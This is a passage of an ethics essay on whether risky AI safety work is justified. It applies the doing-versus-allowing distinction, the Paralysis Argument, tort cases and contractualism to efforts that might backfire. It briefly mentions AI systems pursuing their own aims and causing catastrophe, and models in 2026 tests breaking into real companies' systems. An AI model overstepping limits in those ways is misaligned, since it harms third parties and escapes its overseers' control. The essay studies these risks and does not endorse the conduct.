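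MacAskill and Mogensen argue that a benefit, unlike a harm, does not count for more when one brings it about oneself. Suppose there is only one vial of a drug. You could use it to save one person, or leave it for somebody else who will use it to save five people you cannot reach. You clearly ought to leave it. But if saving people yourself had the same extra weight as killing them yourself, you ought to save the one. Likewise, a researcher who could lower the risk from AI has no more reason to do it herself than to let somebody else do it equally well.

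Defenders of the distinction usually appeal to rights. Foot distinguished rights to be helped from rights against interference, and thought the latter took more to override. Warren Quinn argued in 1989 that if others could kill a man whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose, his body would in effect belong to the community. Frances Howard-Snyder objected that this shows only that some rights must take precedence, and that favoring rights over the upper half of the body would be no more arbitrary than favoring rights against interference. Fiona Woollard tried to fill this gap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, she holds that a person's body is truly his only if a ban on doing harm protects it from others and a permission to allow harm protects him from having to let them use it whenever they need help.

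James Rachels gave the best-known argument against the distinction between doing harm and allowing it in 1975. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones intends to do the same but finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and leaves him there. Jones seems as wicked as Smith, and Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Quinn answered that the distinction concerns how much it takes to justify an act, and that an unjustified failure to save may be just as bad as an unjustified killing. His answer fits AI safety work well, because few people think its practitioners are wicked, and the dispute is about whether the good they hope to do justifies the danger they may add.

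Psychologists have raised a different doubt. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose a treatment plan for a disease expected to kill 600. When one plan would save 200 people for certain and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain plan. When the same plan was described as one under which 400 people would die, only 22% chose it. People seem to dislike a loss more than missing an equal gain, and a change of wording can make the same outcome look like either. Frances Kamm replied with a case in which everyone faces a loss. Five healthy people need an antidote before a plague of snakes arrives, and the driver taking them to hospital can get there in time only by running over a healthy person in the road. It still seems wrong for the driver to run that person over.

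Kamm's case shows that the distinction is more than a trick of wording, but the doubt has some force for AI. A driver can see that the walker will live if he stops, whereas nobody can observe the 10% risk that people would face without the hypothetical effort. Someone who estimated that risk at 12% would call the same result a success.

### The odds a helper needs

MacAskill and Mogensen extend the asymmetry to uncertain outcomes by imagining a pair of enchanted dice, the Dice of Fortuna, sealed in a box. Anyone who shakes the box gets a dollar. Somebody's life is saved if the dice show less than their average total, and somebody dies if they show the average or more. They think that on standard non-consequentialist views, which hold that consequences are not the only thing that makes an act right or wrong, nobody should shake the box.

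The dice are meant to offer roughly even odds, but an ordinary pair of six-sided dice totals seven or more on 21 of its 36 possible rolls, so someone who counted all lives equally would also refuse to roll them. A fair coin avoids this problem. If heads saves a life and tails takes one, the expected number of deaths is the same whether or not anyone tosses it, so a person who only counts lives would toss it for the dollar. Someone who gives extra weight to the death she would cause would have to refuse.

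To turn such judgments into a rule, MacAskill and Mogensen use a method from the philosopher Seth Lazar. The agent ranks every possible outcome by how strongly her moral reasons favour it, and the description of each outcome includes whether she has killed anyone. In Rescue, the outcome in which she kills one and saves five ranks below the outcome in which she lets the five die. She gives each outcome a number that reflects its rank. For each act, she multiplies each outcome's number by its probability and adds the results, then chooses the act with the highest total.

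Suppose that harm done counts *k* times as much as harm prevented. An effort has a chance *p* of lowering the risk by *a* points, and otherwise it raises the risk by *b* points. Its expected benefit is *pa*, and its weighted expected harm is (1 − *p*)*kb*. The effort is justified on this weighting only if *pa* is greater than (1 − *p*)*kb*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *kb* / (*a* + *kb*). When *a* and *b* are equal, this threshold reduces to *k* / (*k* + 1), which is the ordinary break-even chance of 1/2 when *k* is 1.

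| Weight on harm done (*k*) | Success and backfire equally large | Backfire twice as large | Success twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 67% | 80% | 50% |
| 5 | 83% | 91% | 71% |
| 10 | 91% | 95% | 83% |

By the same calculation, when success and backfire are equally large, an attempt with a known chance *p* of success passes only if *k* is below *p* / (1 − *p*). That limit is 1.5 for a 60% chance and about 1.04 for a 51% chance. Schmied's 60% for the whole safety field would therefore fail if harm done counted twice as much as harm prevented. Karnofsky's estimate for a single project, barely above 50%, would fail on almost any view that gave harm done extra weight.

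An effort with modest odds of success can still pass if its worst result is much smaller than its best. If backfiring would do a tenth as much harm as success would do good, a 50% chance of success is just enough at *k* = 10. Extra weight on harm is therefore a reason to prefer projects whose failures do little damage, even if their expected benefit is somewhat lower. It does not count against studying an effort first, because a helper who drops every effort the study rules out does no harm for *k* to multiply.

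### How much extra weight

Philosophers who accept the asymmetry seldom put a number on it, but their verdicts on particular cases imply limits. If it is wrong to kill one person to save five, *k* is at least 5, and an effort with equal possible gains and losses needs at least an 83% chance of success. D'Alessandro's *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* describes a popular view called moderate deontology, on which the reasons against harming are much stronger than the reasons to benefit, but not infinitely stronger. Someone who holds this view may accept killing one person to save a million, which puts *k* between 5 and a million and the required chance between 83% and 99.9999%. Strict deontologists, who think it wrong to kill one person even to save a million, have no finite *k*.

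Another case points to a much lower figure. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one. Most people think she may turn it, which implies that *k* is less than 5. Kamm adds that it would be wrong to turn the trolley away from five people towards five others, so *k* is still more than 1. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who introduced the bystander case, eventually decided that the bystander may not turn the trolley, but most philosophers still think she may.

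If most people are right about both cases, there is no single *k*, and the weight of a harm depends on how it comes about. One suggestion is that the bystander diverts an existing danger, whereas the driver on the beach path creates a new one. A safety effort that backfires does neither, since it enlarges a danger that everybody already faces. Neither case therefore settles the weight for AI. The invented effort passes if *k* is 1.4 and fails if it is 1.6, and intuitions about trolleys are not precise enough to distinguish the two. Both cases also differ from a safety effort in that the person who dies gains nothing from the rescue, whereas a safety effort endangers the people it is meant to protect.

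### The Paralysis Argument

Giving extra weight to harm has a strange consequence in ordinary life. MacAskill and Mogensen think that anyone who drives to a supermarket is doing something very like shaking the box of dice. Southan, in *Summary*, a digest written for the Global Priorities Institute, sets out the argument as six premises:

1. Doing harm is worse than allowing an equal harm.
2. Doing harm is more wrong than bringing about an equal benefit is right, so the benefit does not make up for the harm.
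3. Allowing a benefit is as good as bringing it about.
4. The moral importance of what we do depends mainly on its indirect effects over the long run, and we count as bringing those effects about.
5. We have no reason to think that our everyday actions cause much more benefit than harm.
6. Someone who stays still allows the distant future to happen and does not bring it about.

If all six are true, everyone ought to move as little as possible until they die of thirst. MacAskill and Mogensen treat this conclusion as absurd, and as a sign that at least one of the usual non-consequentialist beliefs must be given up.

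They support the fourth premise with the effect in Greaves's kerb example, where a small delay changes which child is conceived. A car on the road delays other drivers too, and milliseconds can decide which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg. The average American driver has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in a thousand are fatal, so roughly one new driver in a hundred will be involved in a fatal crash. The trip for a pint of milk will eventually cause some road deaths and prevent others, because it changes which drivers are born.

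Greaves would call this simple cluelessness. The unknown deaths and rescues cancel out for someone who only counts lives, but not for someone who gives harm extra weight. Whenever *k* is more than 1, equal chances of killing and saving count against acting, and the milk is far too unimportant to outweigh that.

Non-consequentialists might reply that unforeseeable effects do not matter morally. MacAskill and Mogensen ask what would make an effect unforeseeable. If the test is a probability below some fixed level, a person who may ignore a small risk that pressing a button will kill one person may also ignore the same risk that it will kill a million. That cannot be right, so any acceptable cut-off must fall as the possible harm grows. This holds whatever one thinks of the rest of the argument, and it means that people running an AI project cannot ignore a chance of contributing to a catastrophe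 merely because it is tiny.

A long and obscure chain of causes does not excuse the person who starts it. They imagine a conjuror with a huge sealed machine whose workings he does not understand. He knows only that pressing a button will start millions of mechanisms and that, at the end, a woman in the front row will be dead. Anyone who presses the button kills her, however complicated the machinery.

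The sixth premise looks weaker. Suppose an earthquake throws a man on top of someone else, who will suffocate unless he moves. Staying still can then be a way of doing harm, not merely of allowing it. MacAskill and Mogensen say they are not fully confident that their argument requires stillness, but they suspect that any alternative requirement, such as following every impulse and never making plans, would be about as unattractive.

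### The way out and its odds

MacAskill and Mogensen think the most promising escape is to work for the very long-term future, for example by reducing the risk that an engineered pandemic wipes out humanity. The harm-benefit asymmetry allows a harm that comes with a large enough benefit, and the survival of civilisation might be large enough. This escape is very demanding because, in their words, "your every motion must be at the service of posterity". They add that non-consequentialists who take it can no longer complain that consequentialism asks too much.

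Southan points out that the escape depends on two further claims: that large benefits can excuse harms, and that tireless work on the long-run future reliably produces such benefits. Sign uncertainty threatens the second claim. If the work is nearly as likely to damage the future as to improve it, the worker is shaking the box of dice again with far more at stake.

MacAskill and Mogensen support the escape by pointing to the size of the future. They quote Nick Bostrom's calculation that lowering the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. But a project that might lower the risk by that amount might instead raise it by as much, and the loss would be just as large. Multiplying both *a* and *b* by a trillion in the formula leaves the required chance the same. The size of the future is enough to outweigh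 the trip to the supermarket, but it doesn't make the work more likely to help.

The escape would work if the odds were good or if the possible success were much larger than the possible backfire. Karnofsky's figure of barely above 50% was an estimate about everyone who will ever live, the group that matters here. Anyone who accepts this figure, along with the first five premises, has no better excuse for working on AI safety than for driving to the shop. MacAskill and Mogensen mention pandemics and climate change rather than AI. It may be easier to tell which efforts help in those fields, though Karnofsky's remark about malaria nets suggests he would doubt it.

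D'Alessandro reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in an essay posted on the EA Forum in September 2022. He argued that any act that makes humanity more likely to last a long time also makes suffering on an astronomical scale more likely, so someone who gives great weight to harm should avoid prolonging the future, whatever else is at stake. He concluded that the Paralysis Argument would scare non-consequentialists away from long-term work instead of recruiting them to it.

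This objection succeeds against someone who sets *k* very high. It is weaker against someone who counts harm double and thinks a good long future far more likely than a terrible one, because the possible gain is then much bigger than the possible loss. It also leaves out work aimed at preventing the suffering itself, though some of that work might backfire too, given MichaelStJules's doubts about safety research.

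### Objections to the argument

D'Alessandro also attacked the argument itself. Having a child starts the same kind of unpredictable chain of events as a trip to the shop, and starts it on purpose. If the asymmetry were strong enough to forbid the trip, it would also forbid having children. Most deontologists who have considered the question believe that having children is permissible, and many of them accept something like the asymmetry. D'Alessandro inferred that the asymmetry, properly understood, is not strong enough to paralyse anyone.

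This inference assumes that people who think having children is fine have good judgment, and D'Alessandro acknowledged that it does not show where the argument goes wrong. It also does not settle how large *k* is. If an ordinary life contains twenty times as much benefit as harm, having a child would be permissible even with a *k* of 10. But if an AI project's possible good and possible harm are about the same size, a *k* of 10 would rule it out unless its chance of helping were above about 91%.

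D'Alessandro also suggested several ways a deontologist could resist. In the most persuasive, a motorist cuts in front of a man on his way to rob a bank. The robbery happens a few minutes late and a little differently, but the motorist has not harmed the bank's staff, since a robbery was going to happen anyway. Similarly, delaying a conception changes which child is born but not how many. This answer works well for the supermarket case, where the change merely replaces one ordinary set of lives with another. It does not help someone whose safety project backfires, because raising the risk from 10% to 12% adds deaths, as if the motorist had caused a second robbery.

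In his blog post *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), the philosopher Richard Chappell considered a different reply, which he credited to David O'Brien. The Doctrine of Double Effect treats harm that someone intends, or uses as a means, as harder to justify than harm she only foresees as a side effect. The shopper does not intend the road deaths and gains nothing from them, so if the special rule against harming covers only intended harm, she may buy her milk. A safety worker does not intend to speed up a race either, so on this view the possible harm would count at its ordinary weight, and the invented effort, with its 60% chance, would be permissible.

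This reply gives up the verdict in Rescue. The driver on the beach path does not intend the walker's death, since he would be delighted if she jumped aside, so the Doctrine of Double Effect would let him drive over her to save five. Chappell guessed that most non-consequentialists would want to keep the rule that forbids this. He later added a note about a 2014 paper by Howard Nye. The paper makes an argument very similar to the Paralysis Argument, and it also argues against this reply by comparing small harms used as a means with large harms that are side effects.

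Chappell suspected that the special rule against harming reflects how vividly we picture the victim. We give great weight to the walker on the path because the driver can see her, and almost none to strangers who will die in a crash a century from now. If vividness is a bad reason for counting one death more than another, the rule against harming people we can see loses its support, and *k* is 1 for everyone. He gave no evidence for this diagnosis. Quinn's argument about who owns a person's body does not depend on seeing the person, so a defender of the distinction can still appeal to it. D'Alessandro himself favours Charlotte Unruh's answer, which attaches the extra weight only to acts that raise somebody's risk beforehand.

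None of these replies refutes the argument without giving something up, but together they make it doubtful that ordinary life is like a series of dice rolls. They defend AI safety work much less well, because people in the field can name many of its possible harms in advance. Someone who knows how her project might raise the danger cannot claim that she is only changing the future in unpredictable ways.

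### When other people do the damage

Much of the harm that safety work might do would depend on other people's decisions. For example, a researcher makes a model easier to steer, a company sells it, a rival hurries to catch up, and years later someone uses a descendant of the model to attack a power grid. It is not obvious that the researcher has done harm in the sense that counts for more than harm prevented.

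In a passage that MacAskill and Mogensen quote, Quinn says the distinction between doing and allowing should not apply to distant harms that are "more directly traceable to the wrongful agency" of people closer to the damage. In a 2012 paper, Woollard considered the idea that bringing about harm through another agent's voluntary action might not count as harming.

MacAskill and Mogensen reply with the case of an arms trader. A brutal dictatorship offers to buy a large quantity of weapons from him, and he knows it will use them to murder civilians. He also knows that if he refuses, a less scrupulous competitor will make the sale. MacAskill and Mogensen think he should refuse. The natural explanation, they think, is that selling would make him an active party to the murders, although the dictator's men would do the killing. They accept that it often sounds odd to say that someone "did" a harm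 that another person carried out, but they attribute this to how we talk. Foot had noted that having someone killed isn't strictly killing him, but seems morally just the same.

The trader's case shows that another person's choice does not always remove one's own responsibility, but it is a poor model for most safety research. The trader knows his customer, what the weapons are for and that murder will follow. Someone who publishes a training method knows none of these things, and most people who use the method will do so for ordinary tasks such as answering email. We can also explain why the trader must refuse without claiming that he harms anyone, since people have good reason to stay out of a murderer's plans whether or not taking part counts as harming the victim.

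Whether Quinn's exemption covers a safety worker depends on who comes between her and the harm. It covers her if a terrorist misuses a model, since the terrorist acts wrongly and is far closer to the deaths. As Quinn worded it, it does not clearly cover her if a competitor speeds up, because competing is legal and most people do not consider it wrong. It does not cover her if an AI system causes a catastrophe by pursuing its own aims, unless the system is an agent that can act wrongly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woollard holds in a 2023 paper that how the distinction applies to people who design and use machines depends partly on norms that society has yet to establish.

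The cyber tests of 2026 are easier to judge. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic told models to attack, the models broke into real companies, and no one else's free choice came in between. On Quinn's account, a person can do harm through an object's action, as when he lets a train run on because it is taking him where he wants to go. The testers did not want to reach real companies, so their case does not fit this account perfectly. But they started the attacks, and by Foot's standard, starting a harmful sequence is doing harm.

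If a company's promise falsely reassures legislators and they drop a strict law, the company has removed a protection that people would otherwise have had. Foot classed removing a barrier as a form of allowing harm. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland treat it as a third category, easier to justify than doing harm but harder to justify than merely allowing it. Matthew Hanser thinks it is normally on a par with allowing harm, but worse when the protection did not belong to the person who removed it. A public law does not belong to the company, so on Hanser's account the company would have acted worse than a bystander who merely allowed the harm.

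A simple way to combine these views is to let *k* shrink as the link between act and harm becomes less direct. A reader of Chappell's post proposed something like this, in which the extra weight falls with each step between the agent's decision and the final damage. Chappell replied that this would excuse too much in the conjuror's case, where a woman dies in front of the person who pressed the button, even though millions of steps come between. What the person could foresee seems a better guide than the number of steps. OpenAI's safety researchers could not easily have predicted in 2017 that training on human feedback would help set off a commercial race. Anyone who develops a similar method now can consult that history, so they have less excuse for giving such harms only their ordinary weight.

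### "Someone else would have done it"

Karnofsky's point that others would take Anthropic's place is relevant to whether the company's work raises the danger. If rivals would have done exactly the same thing at the same time, the company has not increased the danger.

The company may still have done harm. Howard-Snyder describes an SS officer, Franz, who tortures a prisoner to death. If Franz had stayed at home, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same moment. The prisoner is no worse off because Franz was there, but Franz plainly killed him, and Hans's availability does not lessen the wrong. The arms trader is in a similar position, since the dictator will get his weapons either way.

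The formula for the required chance can therefore miss grave wrongs entirely, because it uses the difference that an effort makes, which for Franz is zero. An engineer who trains a dangerous model differs greatly from Franz, because she does not intend harm and may well believe that she is preventing it. But if she thinks the model is likely to kill people, she cannot defend herself merely by pointing to a competitor who would have trained it instead. She would also have to argue, as Karnofsky does, that her presence makes the outcome better, which again raises the question of how likely her effort is to help.

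Nathan Hanna imagines someone who poisoned a teapot this morning and could still warn the man who will drink from it this afternoon. If she has to choose between warning him and saving five strangers from drowning, it seems she must warn him, so stopping one's own past act from killing is more urgent than an ordinary rescue. But if she could reach him in time only by driving over somebody lying in the road, she must not do it, even if five people were about to drink. A founder or donor who has come to believe that he helped start a dangerous race therefore has a stronger reason than a stranger to try to reduce the danger, but he is no more entitled than a stranger to risk other people's lives in the attempt.

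## Putting people at risk for their own sake

A surgeon whose operation goes wrong kills the patient he was trying to save. Similarly, a safety effort that backfires mostly endangers the people it was meant to protect. Many people who would forbid the driver on the beach path to kill one person to save five would still let the surgeon operate.

### An operation on an unconscious patient

A patient arrives at a hospital unconscious after a car crash. Without an operation, 50 of every 100 people with her injuries die. An operation saves 35 of those 50 but kills 5 who would have recovered without it, so 20 die in total. No test can show whether it will save this patient, kill her or make no difference. Almost everyone thinks the surgeon should operate. Someone who counted deaths caused as ten times worse than deaths allowed would have to disagree, since the 5 deaths caused would count as 50,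 more than the 35 prevented. But people who give extra weight to causing harm mostly object to harming one person to save another, and here the person put at risk is also the one who may benefit.

The purpose of a risk matters as well as its size. In *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, Bowen (2022) imagines a woman who plays Russian roulette once on her sleeping housemate, with one bullet in six chambers, and fires an empty one. Some operations also carry a one-in-six chance of death, but the surgeon takes that risk to save the patient's life. Bowen argues that the housemate was not harmed, since she is no worse off than if nobody had come in, and that the wrong must lie elsewhere. If he is right, people endangered by a failed safety effort may have a complaint even if the catastrophe never comes.

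The operation is much harder to justify if somebody else bears the risk. Suppose it is safe for the patient but draws electricity from a ward where a man depends on a ventilator, and this has a 5% chance of killing him. The surgeon would still prevent 35 deaths for every 5 caused, but the man gets nothing in return, and if he died the surgeon could not tell his family that the risk had been in his interest.

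If the patient is awake, the surgeon must ask her before operating, even if he is sure she will agree. The odds are the same as before, but she may care about things he has not considered, such as the chance of surviving with brain damage. If she refuses, he must not operate, although her refusal will probably kill her.

Courts have reached much the same conclusions. In *Re F* (1989), Lord Goff said in the House of Lords that a doctor may treat a patient who cannot consent if the treatment is reasonable and in her best interests, but not against her known wishes. In *Malette v Shulman* (1990), an Ontario doctor had given blood to an unconscious Jehovah's Witness who carried a card refusing it. The transfusion may well have saved her life, but the court awarded her $20,000.

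A doctor can also be liable for not getting a patient's informed consent, even when asking for it would not have changed the danger. In *Chester v Afshar* (2004), a surgeon operated competently on a woman's back but had not warned her of a 1–2% risk of serious nerve damage, which she then suffered. If he had warned her, she would not have had the operation that day but might well have had it later, at the same risk. The House of Lords held him liable by three votes to two.

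### Rescuers who do a bad job

A rescuer may also do the work badly, and English courts then ask whether he left people worse off than if he had stayed away. In December 1936 a high tide broke a river wall in Suffolk and flooded the farmland behind it. The local catchment board had the power, but no duty, to repair the wall. It sent a small, inexperienced crew, and the land stayed under water for 178 days. A competent crew could have closed the gap in about 14 days. In *East Suffolk Rivers Catchment Board v Kent* (1941), the House of Lords held that the board was not liable to the farmers, because the tide had caused the flood and the board's only duty was not to add to the damage. Lord Atkin dissented, arguing that once the board had chosen to help, it had to take reasonable care.

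*Capital and Counties v Hampshire* (1997) shows what counts as adding to the damage. At a burning office building in Basingstoke, a fire officer ordered the sprinklers off before his crews had found the centre of the fire, which then spread and destroyed the building. The Court of Appeal held the fire authority liable. In two appeals heard at the same time, it cleared a London brigade that had left without checking properly for smouldering debris and a Yorkshire brigade whose hydrants had failed, because, although they had not helped enough, they had not made the fires worse.

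A rescuer can also make things worse by getting in the way of someone else. In *Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley* (2024), a man who had an accident on an icy road was trying to warn traffic, but stopped when the police came. The police put out a warning sign, then later took it away and left with the ice still there. Another driver soon died in a crash. The UK Supreme Court rejected the claim against the police because nothing showed that the officers should have known the man would otherwise have kept warning traffic. If they had known, they might have been liable for causing him to stop.

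American law gives more weight to whether the person relied on the help. Section 323 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of case law that the American Law Institute published in 1965, applies to anyone who undertakes to protect another person, paid or not. He is liable for physical harm caused by his carelessness if it increased the risk or if the other person was hurt because she relied on him. In *Indian Towing v United States* (1955), the Supreme Court held that the Coast Guard had no duty to run a lighthouse, but that once it ran one and sailors relied on the light, it had to keep the light working or warn them that it was out.

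The English rule would excuse a foundation that paid for useless safety research but not a laboratory whose careless test let a model break into a stranger's computers. The American rule about reliance roughly fits a company that publishes a safety framework, lets legislators count on it and then neglects it. A court would still need a victim whose physical injury it could trace to the neglect.

These rules are a limited guide to conduct. They penalise carelessness, so a surgeon who does everything properly and still kills his patient is not liable, and neither, probably, is someone who launches the hypothetical effort with good reason and sees it backfire. Courts also judge injuries that have already happened, whereas someone deciding whether to launch an effort knows only the odds. Even where the law requires rescue, it may offer little guidance on danger to the person in need. French criminal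 law punishes people who fail to help someone in peril when they could do so without risk to themselves or to third parties, but the article includes nothing about risk to the victim.

### Justifying a risk to each person

Moral philosophers have a way of judging a risk beforehand that is close to the surgeon's reasoning. Scanlon, who proposed the rescue principle, holds more generally that an act is right if one can justify it to every person it affects, a view called contractualism. Each person objects only on her own behalf, and nobody may add up the small complaints of many people to outweigh one person's large complaint. One must therefore save Ann from a fatal illness rather than spare any number of other people a headache. Contractualism needs an account of risk because people seldom know whom their acts will harm.

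On the ex ante version of the account, a person objects to the prospects she faced before anyone knew the result. On the ex post version, the complaint belongs to whoever ends up hurt, and it keeps its full strength however unlikely she was to be the victim. Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) is the leading defence of the ex ante version. As Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) presents it, Frick's main example concerns a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines. Rüger puts a healthy life at 10, life with a paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0.

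| Vaccine | Result | Expected well-being of each child |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with one paralysed leg | 8 |
| 2 | Each child separately has a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death | 9.99 |
| 3 | 999,000 children stay healthy, and 1,000 whom doctors can name beforehand die | 10 for most, 0 for the 1,000 |

Frick would choose vaccine 2. A doctor who cared only about Ann would give it to her, and the same holds for each of the other 999,999 children. Whatever happens afterwards, the doctor can tell every family that he did what was best for their child. If he chooses vaccine 3, he cannot say that to the 1,000 families. Someone who takes the ex post view prefers vaccine 1 to both others, because under vaccine 2 it is practically certain that at least one child will die, and dying is worse than losing the use of a leg.

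Suppose a doctor has a drug with the same odds as the invented effort, a 60% chance of taking two points off a patient's risk of death and a 40% chance of adding two. The drug suits most patients' genes but not all, and no test can tell which patients it suits. If she had nothing better, she should give it to a patient who could not be consulted, since on average it would lower his risk from 10% to 9.6%. Frick's argument extends this to everybody, because the effort lowers each person's risk by the same amount. Someone who gave double weight to deaths caused would reject both the drug and the effort, since the 0.8% chance of causing a death would count as 1.6%, which is more than the 1.2% chance of preventing one. Few people would accept this for the drug, and if they think the effort is different, they need a reason other than the odds.

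Charlotte Unruh reaches a similar result from the duty not to harm. *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (Unruh, 2023) considers the view that when an act raises nobody's prior risk, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. She offers this as an answer to the Paralysis Argument, and gives the cases behind it in her doctoral thesis, *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations* (Unruh, 2020). If Ann puts a rock on the rail of a motorway bridge, where it will probably fall, she endangers drivers who were safe. If a rock is already there and she swaps it for an identical one, the new rock will fall at a different moment and may kill a different driver, but no driver's risk has gone up. Ann will still have killed whoever dies, but Unruh thinks the swap is much easier to justify than putting a rock there in the first place.

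Her vaccination case is a less strained example. An officer must vaccinate a population against an outbreak and knows that some vials in the store contain the disease. A second store has the same proportion of bad vials and involves less paperwork. If he uses the second store, different people will fall ill because of his choice, but nobody's chance of getting a bad vial changes. It seems permissible for him to save himself the paperwork. If convenience can justify his choice when everyone's risk stays the same, reducing everyone's risk should be a stronger justification, and the invented effort does reduce it on average.

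Unruh also allows people to raise others' risk slightly in ordinary life, since someone who could never drive or use a gas stove would hardly own her body or her possessions. This exception would not cover a safety project that did raise people's risk, because the danger would be too large and its founder could give up the project without giving up control of her life.

### The ambulance that kills to save

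MacAskill and Mogensen deny that lowering everyone's risk removes the objection to doing harm. In an example they take from Frances Kamm, a town is considering buying an ambulance with a computer that can stop the driver from braking. If the ambulance is carrying several patients to hospital and someone is in the way, the computer prevents braking when it would cost more lives than running that person over. Everyone in the town is as likely to need the ambulance as to be in its way, so buying it improves everyone's chance of survival. MacAskill and Mogensen think buying it would still be wrong. They add that the purchase would seem just as wrong if every vehicle drove itself, so the objection does not depend on the town using the computer to get round a rule that binds human drivers.

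Unruh replies that the rule against harm applies to each kind of harm separately, and that a benefit of another kind does not cancel the harm. The rule would still count against a company's product that raised people's risk of one cancer and lowered their risk of another by the same amount. It also counts against the special ambulance, which makes people more likely to be run over and killed, even though it makes them more likely to reach hospital alive. But a town may buy another ordinary ambulance, which will cause some accidents, if it also gives its ambulance drivers extra training that prevents at least as many.

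This reply would create a problem for AI safety work. Suppose that 7 percentage points of the 10% risk come from systems that act against human wishes and 3 from people who misuse them. Research that makes systems easier to steer might cut the 7 to 6.1 and raise the 3 to 3.5, so that everyone's total risk falls to 9.6%. On Unruh's account, the rule against harm would apply with its usual force to the added half point, which at double weight would outweigh the 0.9-point benefit. But someone could describe both risks as a single kind, death caused by AI, and the added harm would then get no extra weight. Whether the research is permissible should not depend on how finely we classify deaths.

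The reply also rules out too much. Operating on the unconscious patient raises her risk of dying from a surgeon's mistake and lowers her risk of dying from her injuries. If the rule against harm applied to the operation with its usual force, a surgeon who gave harm a weight of ten could not operate. The appeal to her overall prospects was meant to avoid that conclusion.

A better way to distinguish the ambulance from the invented effort is to ask whether anyone benefits from the death. The ambulance kills somebody who is otherwise in no danger in order to save its passengers, who benefit from his death. Nobody benefits when a safety effort backfires. In this respect the effort is more like an ordinary ambulance, which towns readily buy even though it occasionally hits a pedestrian by accident. But some safety work does resemble Kamm's case. When the AI Security Institute gave its agents internet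 access to make a test realistic, it exposed strangers to attack so that the public could learn what the models would do. Those strangers were also members of the public and stood to gain from safer AI, but the institute could have protected them by spending more on a realistic imitation of the internet.

### Complaints after the event

Rüger objects that ex ante justification depends too much on ignorance. In his example, a villain has shut 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 of heavy glass and one of ordinary glass. He will shoot either at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the 25 others, where broken glass will disfigure the hostages and reduce their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, a contractualist must save her, since her complaint is far stronger than anyone else's.

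Suppose that the boxes are opaque. Shooting at the ordinary box gives each hostage an expected well-being of 25/26 × 10, or about 9.6, while shooting at the others gives about 9.5. Ex ante contractualism now recommends letting the villain kill the person in the ordinary box. Rüger sees no reason why painting the boxes should decide whether Zeta dies. He concludes that Frick's view implicitly lets numbers count, since many small losses have outweighed one death.

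His objection is strong against efforts that will certainly kill some people, even if nobody knows which. It is weaker against the invented effort if the danger is a catastrophe that would kill everyone. Everyone would then live or die together, so there is no Zeta whose death spares the others. Michael Otsuka has proposed discounting an ex post complaint by the chance that anybody will suffer the harm. When everyone dies together, that chance is the same as each person's own, 9.6% with the effort and 10% without it, so the two views agree unless one gives extra weight to deaths that the helper causes. They disagree if the catastrophe would kill only some people, as a pathogen that spared the young would. Someone would then die because of a backfire while others survived, and that person's complaint is closer to Zeta's.

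Compensation is another reason to care about particular victims. Unruh, following the legal scholar Barbara Fried, suggests that prior risk should decide whether an act is wrong and the actual result should decide who gets compensation. The officer who chose the second store of vaccine did nothing wrong, but he may owe something to the people who fell ill. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism cannot explain why such people have a claim, since by its standard the risk was already justifiable to them. Whoever is right, compensation is useful after the smaller accidents of AI safety work, and the companies that Anthropic's models broke into can ask for it. But a safety worker who risks a global catastrophe cannot promise to compensate the people it kills.

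Contractualists have had trouble choosing between the ex ante and ex post versions of their view. According to *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012), ex post complaints make most public policy difficult to justify, because almost any large project will kill somebody, while a fully ex ante view is hard to distinguish from adding up harms and benefits. The ex ante view has an advantage in the surgeon's case, because he has only one person to answer to and she cannot learn the result before he must decide. A safety worker is in nearly the same position as the surgeon if everyone shares the same prospects.

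### Whose risk falls

The 9.6% figure assumes that the chance of success is 60%, and the people at risk may not believe this. Someone who thinks the chance is 45% will calculate, using the formula 12 − 4*p*, that the effort raises her risk to 10.2%. She would not accept "we did what was best for you" as a justification, because by her estimate it was not. A patient in her position could refuse the drug. Frick works with epistemic probability, which depends on the available evidence. Rüger reports Frick's view that doctors may use a vaccine without an expensive test to find the children it will not help. But they must be able to defend the limit on what they spent to find out. A safety worker who relies on a 60% estimate should therefore be able to show how she reached it and why she could not reasonably have learned more.

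*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting people's complaints by the objective risk instead of by anyone's ignorance. This handles the opaque boxes case, because the person in the ordinary box was always going to die if the villain shot at it, whether or not anyone could see who it was. The proposal is less helpful for research, because whether a new training technique will make AI systems safer may already depend on undiscovered facts about those systems. If so, the objective chance of backfire is close to 0% or 100%, and the person deciding cannot know which.

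Other people have better grounds for complaint because they would gain from faster AI. Suppose a man has a fatal disease that a more advanced AI system might help to cure. A campaign to slow AI down lowers his risk of death from AI by 0.4 percentage points, like everyone else's, but lowers his chance of a cure by one point, leaving him 0.6 points worse off overall. Ex ante contractualism requires choosing the option that leaves the strongest individual complaint as weak as possible, and his loss of 0.6 points is larger than the 0.4 points anyone else would lose without the campaign. The theory therefore rules out the campaign, even though it would prevent tens of millions of expected deaths.

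This is very hard to accept, which gives contractualists a reason to treat justifiability to each person as one consideration among several. But the man still has a complaint. A campaigner who tells him that the campaign is for his own good is wrong, and should tell him instead that other people's safety matters more. Safety research that accidentally speeds up AI may instead be good for him while raising the danger for his grandchildren.

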